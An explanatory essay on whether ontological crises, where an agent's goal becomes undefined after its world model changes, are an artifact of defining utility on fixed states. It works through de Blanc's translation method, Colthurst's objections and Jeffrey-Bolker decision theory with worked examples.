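# Are Ontological Crises an Artifact of Defining Utility on a Fixed Set of States?

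## What an ontological crisis is, and the claim that it is an artifact

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent adopts a new model of the world in which its goal is not well defined. Suppose an agent's task is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers use classical physics, where the temperature of a gas depends on how fast its atoms move, so they define the goal as a condition on the motion of atoms. Later the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined objects, and its new model of the region may not refer to them. The agent now predicts events better than before, but it can no longer work out which of them it should prefer.

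The case comes from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), a paper from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The problem would arise even if the agent's goal were the right one and temperature were easy to control. Physicists have a quantum definition of temperature, and a human engineer would readily switch to it. The agent cannot switch on the basis of its goal alone, because the goal is a formula about moving atoms and includes no instruction on what to put in their place. Until something supplies that instruction, the agent cannot plan. As de Blanc points out, humans have the same problem. A woman who has tried all her life to do what God wants, and then stops believing in God, still has her habits and her energy, but her goal depends on something she no longer believes exists.

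De Blanc assumes that a goal is a utility function on the possible states in the agent's ontology. His remedy is a procedure for translating that function from old states to new ones, so the goal is still defined on a set of states. Some people think that defining goals this way is what causes ontological crises.

### The terms

An agent's ontology is the set of things, properties and possible states it uses to model the world. The classical agent's ontology contains atoms with positions and velocities. A chess program's ontology contains pieces, squares and whose turn it is.

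A state (or world) is a complete description of how things might be, as detailed as the ontology allows. For the chess program, a state is a full board position and the side to move. The description is complete without the colour of the table, because the program's ontology has no tables.

The remaining terms are easier to explain with a decision problem than with a chessboard. *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (Bradley, 2015) uses the choice between walking to an appointment and taking a bus that may get stuck. The numbers measure how good each result is for the person choosing.

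| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | Late, and a ticket to pay for: −2 | Early, and a ticket to pay for: 1 |
| Walk | A little late, no ticket: −1 | A little late, no ticket: −1 |

The columns are very coarse states. The cells hold outcomes, the things the agent wants to get or avoid. Whether something is a state or an outcome depends on who is choosing. Rain is a state for a farmer but an outcome for a shaman with a rain dance. Bradley credits this observation to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A utility function, U, assigns a number to each state or outcome, with higher numbers for preferred ones. Here it assigns −2 to arriving late with a ticket to pay for.

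A credence, P, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly the agent believes something. Suppose the agent has credence 0.5 in heavy traffic. The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by the agent's credence in the state that would produce it. For the bus this is (0.5 × −2) + (0.5 × 1) = −0.5, and for walking it is −1, so the agent should take the bus. If a radio report raises the credence in heavy traffic to 0.8, the expected utility of the bus drops to −1.4 and the agent should walk.

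The numbers in the table have not changed. The agent's choice has changed because it learned something, which is how the theory should work. An ontological crisis would be more like discovering that traffic does not exist.

A proposition (or event) is something that can be true or false and need not describe the world completely. "Traffic is heavy" leaves the weather, the ticket price and nearly everything else unspecified. Philosophers commonly identify a proposition with the set of worlds in which it is true, which makes states the basic items and propositions sets of them. An algebra is a set of propositions closed under "and", "or" and "not". For example, "traffic is heavy" and "it is raining" generate an algebra of sixteen propositions, including "it is raining or traffic is not heavy". This total counts equivalent propositions once and includes the proposition that is always true and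 the one that is never true.

### Fixing the objects of preference in advance

A kind of theorem that derives utilities from preferences is the standard defence against the charge that utility functions are arbitrary. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a famous one in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains it with holidays. An agent likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, but this ranking doesn't show how far apart the three are. To measure that, von Neumann and Morgenstern use lotteries, which give each outcome a fixed probability. If the agent finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. That is 3/4 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

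The theorem places four conditions on an agent's preferences over lotteries. The agent can compare any two lotteries, and it never ranks them in a circle. For any three lotteries it ranks, some mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order. An agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

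This all starts with a finite set of outcomes that the theorist has already written down. The lotteries are mixtures of those outcomes, and the utility function assigns a value to each outcome in the set and to nothing else. If the agent hears of Dubrovnik for the first time, the theorist must start over with a larger set, and the theorem places no condition on how the new function relates to the old one.

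In a lottery the chances come ready-made. They don't in the bus example, or in most of life, and the statistician Leonard Savage dealt with this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage starts from a set of states and a set of outcomes. An act is a function from states to outcomes: taking the bus is the function that assigns "late, and a ticket to pay for" to heavy traffic and "early, and a ticket to pay for" to light traffic. The agent has preferences among acts, and the expected utility of an act f is

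U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) × P(s),

where the sum runs over all the states s, f(s) is the outcome of the act in that state, and u is the utility function on outcomes. Savage proved that if the preferences satisfy certain axioms, they determine both the credences and the utilities, the latter again up to a choice of zero and unit. To get beliefs and desires out of preferences alone is a remarkable result, and economists in particular have built on it.

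The proof, though, requires the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes, including acts that nobody could perform. The bus table has two states and three distinct outcomes, which makes nine acts, but only two are available. One of the other seven gets the agent there early in heavy traffic and late in light traffic. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) gives a more extreme example, an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it does not. An agent who finds this act absurd must still rank it against going for a walk.

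Savage also wanted outcomes to specify everything that matters to the agent. "I drink lemonade this weekend" is too coarse, because lemonade is better in hot weather than in cold, and the utility of an outcome should not depend on the state in which it occurs. The outcome has to be "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather", plus anything else that makes a difference. The states must then be just as specific, in Savage's phrase "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". Savage knew that people do not make everyday decisions in this much detail. He called the fully specified problem a grand world and allowed the theory to apply also to small worlds, which are coarser problems like the bus table, provided that the coarse version behaves sufficiently like the fine one.

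In a small world or a grand one, someone must choose the sets of states and outcomes before Savage's theory can be applied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Savage takes these sets for granted and that the theory is neutral about what they contain. They could contain all the logically possible states and outcomes, those that some modeller recognises, or those that the agent itself recognises. The choice matters for ontological crises. If the sets contain everything logically possible, the agent never meets a state outside them, but it must have preferences about states it cannot conceive of. The classical agent, for example, would have needed preferences about quantum states before it had the concept of one. If the sets contain only what the agent recognises, a change of ontology replaces the set of states, and with it the set of acts, which removes everything the agent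 had preferences about. Savage's axioms constrain preferences over one set of acts but give no rule for getting from that set to another.

According to Bradley, standard decision theory assumes that agents are aware of all the possibilities relevant to their choice, and where they cannot set out their problem in a table like the one above, the theory is inapplicable rather than false. An agent in an ontological crisis seems to be in that position, because the columns of its table no longer apply.

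### The artifact claim

The mistake may be defining utility on a fixed set of states. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues against a view labelled "reductive utility", on which an agent's beliefs and preferences are about complete physical configurations of the universe, and a utility function assigns a number to each configuration. If such an agent values beauty, its utility function has to detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. Demski prefers the theory of Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, which assigns a number called desirability directly to propositions. "We need not assume there are 'worlds' at all", Demski writes. A world would be a proposition specific enough to settle every question, and there may be no such proposition. Tables and quarks then have the same status, since the agent infers both from experience and can have attitudes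 to propositions about either.

Giving credence and value the same objects is not unusual. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* models rational agents throughout with a credence function and a utility function defined on a single space of propositions.

The proposal looks attractive in the temperature case. The agent attaches a high desirability to the proposition "the region is at 20 degrees", which does not mention atoms. When the agent changes its physics, its beliefs about what makes the proposition true will change, but the proposition and its desirability can apparently stay the same. This leads to the claim that ontological crises are an artifact. On this view, they arise only because decision theorists define utility on a fixed set of states, and anyone who attaches preferences to propositions instead avoids them.

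This thesis goes further than its sources strictly do. Demski's essay is about what it means for a rational agent to have preferences. Ontological crises are not its main subject, although a reviewer of the essay raised them as one of the problems it bears on. Herrmann and colleagues also prefer Jeffrey and Bolker's theory to Savage's, but they say explicitly that they do not claim it solves every problem of agents that are part of the world they model.

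The claim also comes in at least three strengths, and much of the disagreement about it may come from people discussing different versions. A proof that decision theory can do without states would support the weak version below but not the strong one. If a valued proposition had no successor in the new ontology, that would count against the strong version without affecting the weak one.

A utility function defined on the old states assigns no value to a new state. The weak version of the claim is that this formal error cannot occur without a function on states. The weak version is true if a theory of preference, with all its axioms, can be stated without a set of states.

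(b) On the middle version, ordinary growth of knowledge no longer disturbs values. Agents constantly learn new distinctions. For example, someone who has only thought of traffic as heavy or light learns that heavy traffic may be due to roadworks or to an accident, and may care which. The middle version predicts that the old desirabilities will either stay the same or change for reasons the agent can recognise as its own, as they did after the radio report. This does not follow from (a), because desirability is also a function, its domain is an algebra, and new distinctions change that algebra. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats unawareness of some possibilities as a challenge to all existing normative theories of choice, not only to Savage's.

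(c) On the strong version, no problem of carrying values over remains. This version would let the designers of the temperature agent stop worrying. It has to cover the agent whose goal really was about the speed of atoms and which no longer believes in atoms, and the woman who wanted God to be pleased with her. In such cases, either something in the new ontology corresponds to the old proposition, and there must be a way to tell what it is, or nothing does, and the agent must be able to go on without it. "The region is at 20 degrees" seems to carry over easily from classical to quantum physics, but the fact that we can use the same English sentence in both doesn't settle whether it expresses the same proposition.

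## How a utility function on fixed states fails when the states change

In the simplest ontological crisis, an agent has a utility function U defined on the states of an old model, O₀, and comes to believe in a new model, O₁, where U is undefined. De Blanc proposes a way to repair U in this case and gives an example small enough to check by hand.

To choose U directly, a programmer has to understand the states and give each one a number. That may be impossible with a model that the agent has learned from experience. De Blanc therefore wants the programmer to assign utilities once, in a model that is easy to understand, and wants a general procedure to carry them over to other models. In practice the agent might start with a probability distribution over many candidate models, and the programmer would translate U into all of them before switching the agent on. The agent would then have a utility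 for every state in every candidate model, but this would not help if none of those models were correct.

### The corridor

De Blanc's procedure applies to finite state models, whose states the agent cannot observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to its next state, and the agent makes an observation that depends on that state. For each action x, a transition matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each next state given the current one. A single output matrix, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. Every column of these matrices is a probability distribution.

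In the example, the agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and if it moves towards a wall it stays where it is. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, so the two inner cells look the same. In the matrix for moving right, the column for cell 2 has a 1 in the row for cell 3 and zeros elsewhere. The agent wants to stand at the right end, so U = (0, 0, 0, 1). Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

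Intuitively, the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc accepts that it might stop one step short, because the corridor is longer than expected, but finds any other answer counterintuitive.

### Translating new states into old ones

The repair is a map φ from new states to old ones. This direction may look backwards, but the agent needs a number for a new state, and only old states have numbers. The map is stochastic: for each new state s it gives a probability distribution over old states. The translated utility of s is the average

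U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the old states o.

De Blanc places three requirements on φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the states' names. If the models have exactly the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should come close to an exact match. An agent would have no reason to switch to a model with exactly the same structure, so in practice only the near matches matter. De Blanc expects the models to be similar because both describe the same reality.

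To measure how good a match is, de Blanc adds a second map, here called ψ, from old states to new ones. With a good pair of maps, each model can simulate the other, which computer scientists call bisimulation. If we translate a new state into old states with φ, work out the result of an action in the old model, and translate that result back with ψ, we should get something close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations.

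The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q, it is D(P ‖ Q) = Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that P and Q give to the same result. It is zero if they agree and infinite if Q rules out something that P allows. Here P is a model's own prediction and Q is the prediction by way of the other model. For whole matrices, D is the sum over their columns. The procedure looks for the φ and ψ that minimise

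Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

Products of matrices read from right to left, so ψT₀ˣφ means "translate to the old model, act, translate back". (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two terms with A, and the sizes of the matrices then do not fit. The version above follows the paper's explanation in words.)

De Blanc's program searched by hill climbing, starting from random maps and improving them step by step. It found several local optima. This was the best φ from ten runs:

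| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

φ maps each new end cell, which the agent can see, to the corresponding old end cell, and the cell next to it to the old cell next to that end. The new middle cell has no counterpart, so φ divides it about equally between the two old inner cells.

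Even this map predicts some moves badly. If the agent moves right from the middle cell, the new model puts it in cell 4 for certain. In the old model, it starts in cell 2 or 3 and moves to cell 3 or 4. Translated back, that gives a probability of about 0.50 for new cell 5, 0.36 for cell 4 and 0.14 for cell 3. De Blanc's observation that translating to the other model and back nearly recovers the original information holds for the end cells but not for the middle one. The old model has only four cells to represent five, so the middle cell comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276.

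### What the map does to a goal

For the goal of standing at the right end, the translated utilities are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), as they should be. But this goal is easy to translate, because the agent can see the right end in both models and U assigns the same value to every other cell. A map that shuffled the inner cells would therefore have given the same result.

Suppose instead that the agent prefers to be further right, with U = (0, 1, 2, 3). The same φ gives the middle cell a utility of 0.503 × 1 + 0.496 × 2 = 1.495, so the translated utilities are about (0, 1, 1.5, 2, 3). The order is right, but the spacing has changed, which affects how an expected utility maximiser chooses between gambles. In the old model, the agent was indifferent between staying in an inner cell and an even gamble on the two cells next to it. In the new model, staying in cell 4 is worth 2, while an even gamble between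 cells 3 and 5 is worth 2.25, so the agent gambles. In cell 2, staying is worth 1 and an even gamble between cells 1 and 3 is worth only 0.75, so it stays. Learning that the corridor is longer has made the agent risk-seeking near one end and risk-averse near the other. This change comes from using a map that preserves the distance to the nearest end instead of the proportion of the corridor covered, and nothing in the agent's old goal or new evidence supports it.

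Because U′ is an average of old utilities, it also can't be higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest. Someone who wanted to be as far right as possible might think a fifth cell should have a utility of 4, but no choice of φ can produce that value.

The agent may not be justified in averaging the old utilities at all. The weights 0.503 and 0.496 measure how much the middle cell resembles old cells 2 and 3. They are not the probabilities of being in those cells, because the agent no longer believes that either exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem justifies weighting utilities by the probabilities of outcomes, but not by resemblance.

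### The limits of matching by structure

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. De Blanc's paper leaves open what to do when they change, when the models use time steps of different sizes, or when the states are continuous. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) describes de Blanc's paper as a preliminary attempt, and raises the more general question of when a model's answer will stay the same if its number of variables changes.

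The assumption of fixed sensors and motors is hard to give up, because de Blanc's procedure ignores the names of states and only actions and observations connect the two models. Sometimes even these are not enough. Suppose the corridor also contains a sealed box with a lamp inside that is permanently on or permanently off. The lamp affects nothing the agent can see or do, but the agent wants it to be on. The old model now has eight states, and swapping "on" and "off" leaves its structure unchanged. If the new model has a lamp too, then for every φ that matches "on" with "on", another φ matches "on" with "off" and has the same total divergence. The procedure therefore has no way to preserve the agent's goal, even though the goal is clear to us.

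Computing a match has become easier since 2011. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) compares pairs of Markov chains, which are models of this kind without actions. It shows that a standard measure of how differently two chains behave is the lowest average penalty for pairing up their states as both chains run, and it gives a much faster algorithm for computing this measure. The user must supply a penalty for pairing any two states, or labels from which to calculate one. Observations could serve as labels, as they do in effect for de Blanc. But the algorithm works through every pair of states, so it doesn't help with models with too many states to list.

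Much of this literature also relies on information that an agent in a crisis lacks. According to *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), bisimulation metrics compare the immediate rewards in two states as well as what is likely to happen next. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, extend such a metric to states in two different models:

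d(s, s′) = maxₐ { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γW(s, s′, a) }.

Here R₁ and R₂ are the rewards for action a in each model, W is the distance between the two distributions over next states, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. They prove that the best achievable values of s and s′ never differ by more than d(s, s′). This guarantee would be useful to the agent in the corridor, but the agent has rewards only for the old model and is trying to find R₂. De Blanc's method avoids this circularity by comparing observations instead of rewards, so it has no similar guarantee about values.

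### Ten positions that turn out to be a hundred

The smaller of Colthurst's (2013) two objections to de Blanc's approach is that the agent should not have to construct φ. Evidence strong enough to change a scientist's ontology usually suggests how the old ontology relates to the new one. Special relativity, for example, replaced unlimited relative velocities with velocities up to the speed of light, and also explained how to combine them. This seems right for a scientist who reaches a new theory by reasoning about the old one, but it is less clear for an agent that fits a new model to its data from scratch. Such an agent might make better predictions without having any account of how the two models are related.

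Colthurst's larger objection applies even if φ is known. Suppose the old states are the positions 0 to 9 on a line and U(x) = x, so the agent wants to reach 9. The agent then discovers that the line has a hundred positions, 0 to 99. The natural map, φ(x) = floor(x/10), drops the last digit, so the translated utility is a staircase. Every position from 40 to 49 has utility 4, and position 50 has utility 5. The agent gains no utility by walking from 40 to 49, but the step from 49 to 50 is worth as much as a step on the old line. Colthurst thinks the agent really wants something smoother, such as U′(x) = x/10.

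A reply to Colthurst's post correctly points out that de Blanc's φ is stochastic, so the translated utility need not jump. A map could send position 49 to old state 4 with probability 6/11 and to old state 5 with probability 5/11, which gives that position a utility of 49/11. Doing the same along the whole line gives U′(x) = x/11, with no steps. However, de Blanc's criterion doesn't refer to U or require even spacing, and in the corridor it produced increments of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

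Colthurst's own remedy starts from a prior over all the utility functions the agent might adopt on the new states. The agent picks the function with the highest prior probability among those that make the average utility of the new positions within each old position equal to that old position's utility. Many functions meet this constraint, including the staircase, the straight line x/10 − 0.45 (where the 0.45 only moves the zero point), and a sawtooth on which 40 is better than 49. The agent has to use the prior to choose among them. The prior expresses what Colthurst calls "meta-preferences", such as a preference for utility functions that are smooth, symmetrical or simple to compute.

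Colthurst does not think mathematics alone can supply a robot's meta-preferences. If a robot is risk-averse about one resource and then discovers another, its old utility function doesn't determine how risk-averse it should be about the new one. Its designers have to give it good meta-preferences along with a good initial goal.

### What the formalism contributes

The missing value is a fault of the formalism. Any φ repairs it by making U′ well defined, but the agent can still lose its goal. If φ sends all five new cells to the old right end, each cell gets a utility of 1, and the agent no longer cares where it stands. If φ is a mirror-image map, the agent goes to the wrong end.

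Using complete states also makes this fault more common than necessary, because one irrelevant distinction is enough to cause it. Suppose the chess program learns that tables have colours. A board position and the side to move no longer make a complete state, so none of the old states remain and U is undefined everywhere, although the program's goal is still checkmate. Here the artifact claim looks right, because the problem comes from attaching values to descriptions that must include everything.

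The poor match for the middle cell has a different cause, the change from two inner cells to three. If the agent had switched to another four-cell model with new names, U would have been just as undefined, but relabelling the cells would have solved the problem. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) likewise traces the difficulty to how the old and new categories are related. Moving between models is straightforward when they are connected by a bridge law, which contains terms from both theories, as in the molecular theory of heat. Moving to quantum physics would probably require a broader understanding of how quantum effects differ from the older physics. Restating the goal as a proposition would not remove the difficulty. "I am at the right end" carries over easily because the agent can still see the right end, but "I am in the third cell" still needs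 a counterpart in the new corridor.

In Colthurst's line example, the bridge law is perfect, since each old position corresponds to exactly ten new ones. The agent still does not know whether 49 is better than 40, because the old model represented them as a single position and its old goal did not rank them. Composing U with the floor map gives both positions the same utility, which wrongly turns the lack of a preference into indifference. Removing the utility function on states would remove that error, but the agent would still need a preference between 40 and 49 that it has never had.

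## How Jeffrey-Bolker theory attaches preferences to propositions

In Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), an agent's beliefs and preferences are both about propositions, and there is no separate set of states on which to define a utility function. Ethan Bolker supplied the mathematics, publishing the main theorem in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and interpreting it for decision theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967).

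### One algebra for acts, states and outcomes

Savage treats states, outcomes and acts as three different kinds of thing, whereas Jeffrey treats them all as propositions in one algebra. "Traffic is heavy", "I arrive late" and "I take the bus" differ in subject matter, and the last is an act only because the agent can make it true at will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as slightly uncomfortable, because the agent seems to assess its own options from the outside, as it would the weather.

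Attaching preferences to propositions spares the agent from having to rank every function from states to outcomes. According to Bradley, Jeffrey objected that many of these functions contradict the agent's beliefs about causes. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, makes the same point about gambles. Other theories may require the agent to imagine a gamble in which tomorrow's weather depends on a coin toss. Jeffrey's theory doesn't require this because the agent combines propositions only with "or", and each proposition keeps the probability that the agent really gives it.

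There are no final outcomes either. Savage gives a refreshing swim with friends as an example of an outcome. Broome points out that a swimmer might get cramp and then might drown, so how good the swim is depends on how likely these things are. The same goes for "I swim and get cramp", and for any more detailed description.

Bolker's theorem makes this idea precise by requiring the algebra to be atomless. An algebra is atomless if every proposition, except the impossible one, follows from some stronger proposition that is also possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy justifies this requirement by arguing that any proposition divides into the case where the next toss of a coin would come up heads and the case where it would come up tails, and that further tosses divide it again. A complete description of the world would be an atom, because nothing could be added to it, so an atomless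 algebra contains no such description.

The algebra must also be complete, meaning that for any set of mutually exclusive propositions in it, even an infinite one, it also contains the proposition that at least one of them is true.

No real agent has preferences about infinitely many propositions. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, treat an agent with a complete atomless algebra as an idealised benchmark and assume that real agents have considered only part of that algebra. So although Jeffrey and Bolker do without a fixed set of states, their theorem still starts from a fixed algebra and does not cover changes to it.

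The algebra also has to obey classical logic, which may matter for an agent that switches to quantum physics. Some axiomatic versions of quantum mechanics replace ordinary propositions with the subspaces of a Hilbert space (the kind of vector space in which the theory represents physical states). In these versions, "A and (B or C)" need not be equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)". In *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker recalls that he started this work hoping to prove theorems about that case but never came close. He leaves the question of whether a useful decision theory is possible there as one of the challenges for the reader.

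### Four conditions on preference

In the conditions below, A ≻ B means the agent prefers A to B, A ~ B means it finds them equally good, and A ≽ B means it finds A at least as good as B. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, reads A ≽ B as saying that the agent would be at least as glad to learn that A is true as to learn that B is. The conditions apply to every proposition in the algebra except the impossible one.

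The first condition, ordering, requires that the agent can compare any two propositions (A ≽ B or B ≽ A) and that its preferences are transitive (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C).

Averaging is the condition most distinctive of the theory. If A and B cannot both be true, then

A ≻ B implies A ≻ (A or B) ≻ B, and
A ~ B implies A ~ (A or B) ~ B.

A proposition can't be better than every way it could be true, or worse than every way. For example, if a pay rise would be better news than a bonus, then "a pay rise or a bonus, but not both" is somewhere in between. This condition is weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition on mixtures, because it only covers mixtures of two propositions weighted by the agent's own probabilities for them.

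Impartiality is harder to motivate. Suppose that A and B are equally good and exclude each other, and that C is better than both and excludes both. "A or C" is then worse than C alone, because A might be the one that is true, and the more probable A is, the worse it gets. The same is true of "B or C". So if the agent finds "A or C" and "B or C" equally good, it must consider A and B equally probable. Impartiality requires this test to give the same result whatever third proposition we use:

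If A ~ B, and (A or C) ~ (B or C) for some C that is not as good as A or is better than A, then (A or D) ~ (B or D) for every D,

where A, B and C exclude one another and D excludes A and B.

Broome finds it unsatisfactory that we can only explain this condition by using the weighted averages it is supposed to help us derive, but adds that one of Savage's axioms has the same fault. Jeffrey admitted, "The axiom is there because we need it." Bolker's later paper explains that, without impartiality, the other conditions allow the relative weights of A and B to depend on what we combine them with. They might count equally when combined with something good and unequally when combined with something bad, and then no single probability function could supply the weights.

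The last condition, continuity, rules out sudden jumps. Let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be propositions that each follow from the one before, and let A* be the proposition that at least one of them is true. Then

if B ≻ A* ≻ C, there is a number N such that B ≻ Aₙ ≻ C for every n ≥ N.

For example, Aₙ could be "the rain stops within n minutes" and A* "the rain stops eventually". If A* is better than C and worse than B, the same is true of Aₙ for a long enough wait. (London and Mohseni print this condition with ≽ instead of ≻. That version is too strong. If B and C are both A* itself, it requires Aₙ to become exactly as good as A* after finitely many steps.)

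None of the four conditions refers to a state. The weak version of the artifact claim requires this, and it is why Demski can use the theory to argue against defining utility functions on worlds.

### Desirability as a weighted average

Bolker's existence theorem says that if an agent's preferences on a complete atomless algebra meet these conditions, there are a probability function P and a signed measure m such that, with

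V(A) = m(A) / P(A),

the agent has A ≽ B exactly when V(A) ≥ V(B). V(A) is the desirability of A. A signed measure is like a probability function except that its values can be negative and need not add up to 1. In particular, m(A or B) = m(A) + m(B) if A and B exclude each other. Broome suggests thinking of m as a convenient construction, the product of probability and desirability.

The rule for calculating desirabilities follows in two steps. If A and B exclude each other, both m and P add up, so

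V(A or B) = (m(A) + m(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

Since m(A) = P(A)V(A), and likewise for B, this equals

V(A or B) = (P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

The desirability of "A or B" is therefore the average of the desirabilities of A and B, weighted by how probable each is given that "A or B" is true.

Suppose a hiker considers three kinds of weather for tomorrow:

| | A₁: sunny | A₂: cloudy but dry | A₃: rain |
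|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| V | 10 | 0 | −5 |
| m = P × V | 5 | 0 | −1 |

"It stays dry" is the proposition "A₁ or A₂", so its desirability is (5 + 0) / (0.5 + 0.3) = 6.25. The tautology "A₁ or A₂ or A₃", which is true whatever happens, has a desirability of (5 + 0 − 1) / 1 = 4. This is how good the hiker expects tomorrow to be before hearing a forecast. A proposition is good news if its desirability is above 4 and bad news if it is below 4. "It is not sunny" is bad news, with a desirability of (0 − 1) / (0.3 + 0.2) = −2. The hiker does not mind clouds, but a cloudy day, with a desirability of 0, is also bad news because it rules out sun.

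The desirability of the tautology is the same however the hiker divides up the possibilities. With "sunny" and "not sunny", it is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4. With "dry" and "rain", it is 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × (−5) = 4. Joyce calls this property partition invariance and thinks that every reasonable theory of choice must have it, because people make decisions with coarse descriptions. Savage's formula is certain to give the right answer only in a grand world.

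The same rule applies to acts. If taking the bus doesn't affect the traffic, the desirability of "I take the bus" is −0.5, as in Savage's theory. If an act does affect the probabilities of the states, the rule accounts for this because it uses probabilities conditional on the act. In Bradley's example, people with health insurance may take less care of their health, so buying it makes illness more likely. Savage's theory requires states that do not depend on the act, so the buyer would have to identify all the factors that link insurance to health and build the states out of them. In Jeffrey's theory, the buyer needs only the probability of illness given the purchase.

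Since the averages depend on P, a change of belief can change the desirability of a proposition even if the agent's tastes stay the same. If a new forecast changes the probabilities of sun and cloud to 0.2 and 0.6, the desirability of "it stays dry" falls from 6.25 to 2 / 0.8 = 2.5. The 10 for a sunny day is no more basic than the 6.25, since it might itself be an average of 12 for a sunny day without sunburn and 2 for a sunny day with sunburn, where the probability of sunburn on a sunny day is 0.2. If the hiker then discovers that the sun cream is out of date and that this probability is really 0.5, the desirability of a sunny day drops to 7.

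This complicates the case of the agent that wants a region to be at 20 degrees. "The region is at 20 degrees" also gets its desirability from the ways the agent thinks it could be true, and the agent's physics affects what those ways are and how probable they are. Even if the proposition carries over to the new physics, its desirability may change.

### The impossible proposition

The impossible proposition, written F, has no desirability. F is false whatever happens, so P(F) and m(F) are both 0, and V(F) would be 0/0.

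Averaging leads to the same conclusion without any numbers. F is incompatible with every proposition, and "A or F" is equivalent to A. If the agent preferred A to F, averaging would require A ≻ (A or F), which means A ≻ A and is impossible. If the agent preferred F to A, averaging would require (A or F) ≻ A, which is impossible for the same reason. F would therefore have to be exactly as good as every proposition, which would make all propositions equally good. So an agent that prefers any proposition to another can't rank F.

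Broome shows that the same reasoning excludes any proposition with probability zero. If P(B) = 0, adding B to A does not change the average, so V(A or B) = V(A) even if A is better than B, which contradicts averaging. Bolker's solution was to leave out of the algebra every proposition the agent gives probability zero. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* considers this an advantage, because a theory should not force an agent to evaluate what it is certain will not happen. One reader of that essay objected that a proposition can have probability zero and still be possible. For example, a constant of nature may have some exact value, although each exact value has probability zero. Jeffrey and Bolker's agent can rank propositions that place the constant between two limits, but not those that give it an exact value.

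A proposition has a desirability only if its probability is above zero, but that probability can be arbitrarily small. If P(A) is one in a million and m(A) is ten in a million, V(A) is 10, and it stays 10 as P(A) gets smaller, as long as m(A) shrinks in proportion. A woman who is almost certain that God does not exist can therefore still place a high value on pleasing God. If she becomes completely certain, the desirability of "God is pleased with me" is undefined, not zero.

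### How much the preferences leave open

Bolker's theorem leaves more open than Savage's, which fixes the agent's probabilities and everything about its utilities but the zero and unit. If P and V represent an agent's preferences, so do

P′(A) = P(A)(cV(A) + d) and V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d),

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions:

- ad − bc > 0, which ensures that V′ ranks propositions in the same order as V;
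- cV(T) + d = 1, where T is the tautology, which ensures that P′(T) = 1;
- cV(A) + d > 0 for every A in the algebra except F, which ensures that P′(A) is positive.

Bolker's uniqueness theorem rules out any other way to represent the same preferences. If c = 0, then d = 1, the probabilities stay the same, and only the zero and unit of desirability can change. If c is not 0, the probabilities change too.

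For example, a football fan thinks that her team is as likely to win as to lose, and gives these results desirabilities of 1 and −1. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, her numbers change as follows:

| | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | 1 / 1.5 = 0.67 |
| Lose | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | −1 / 0.5 = −2 |

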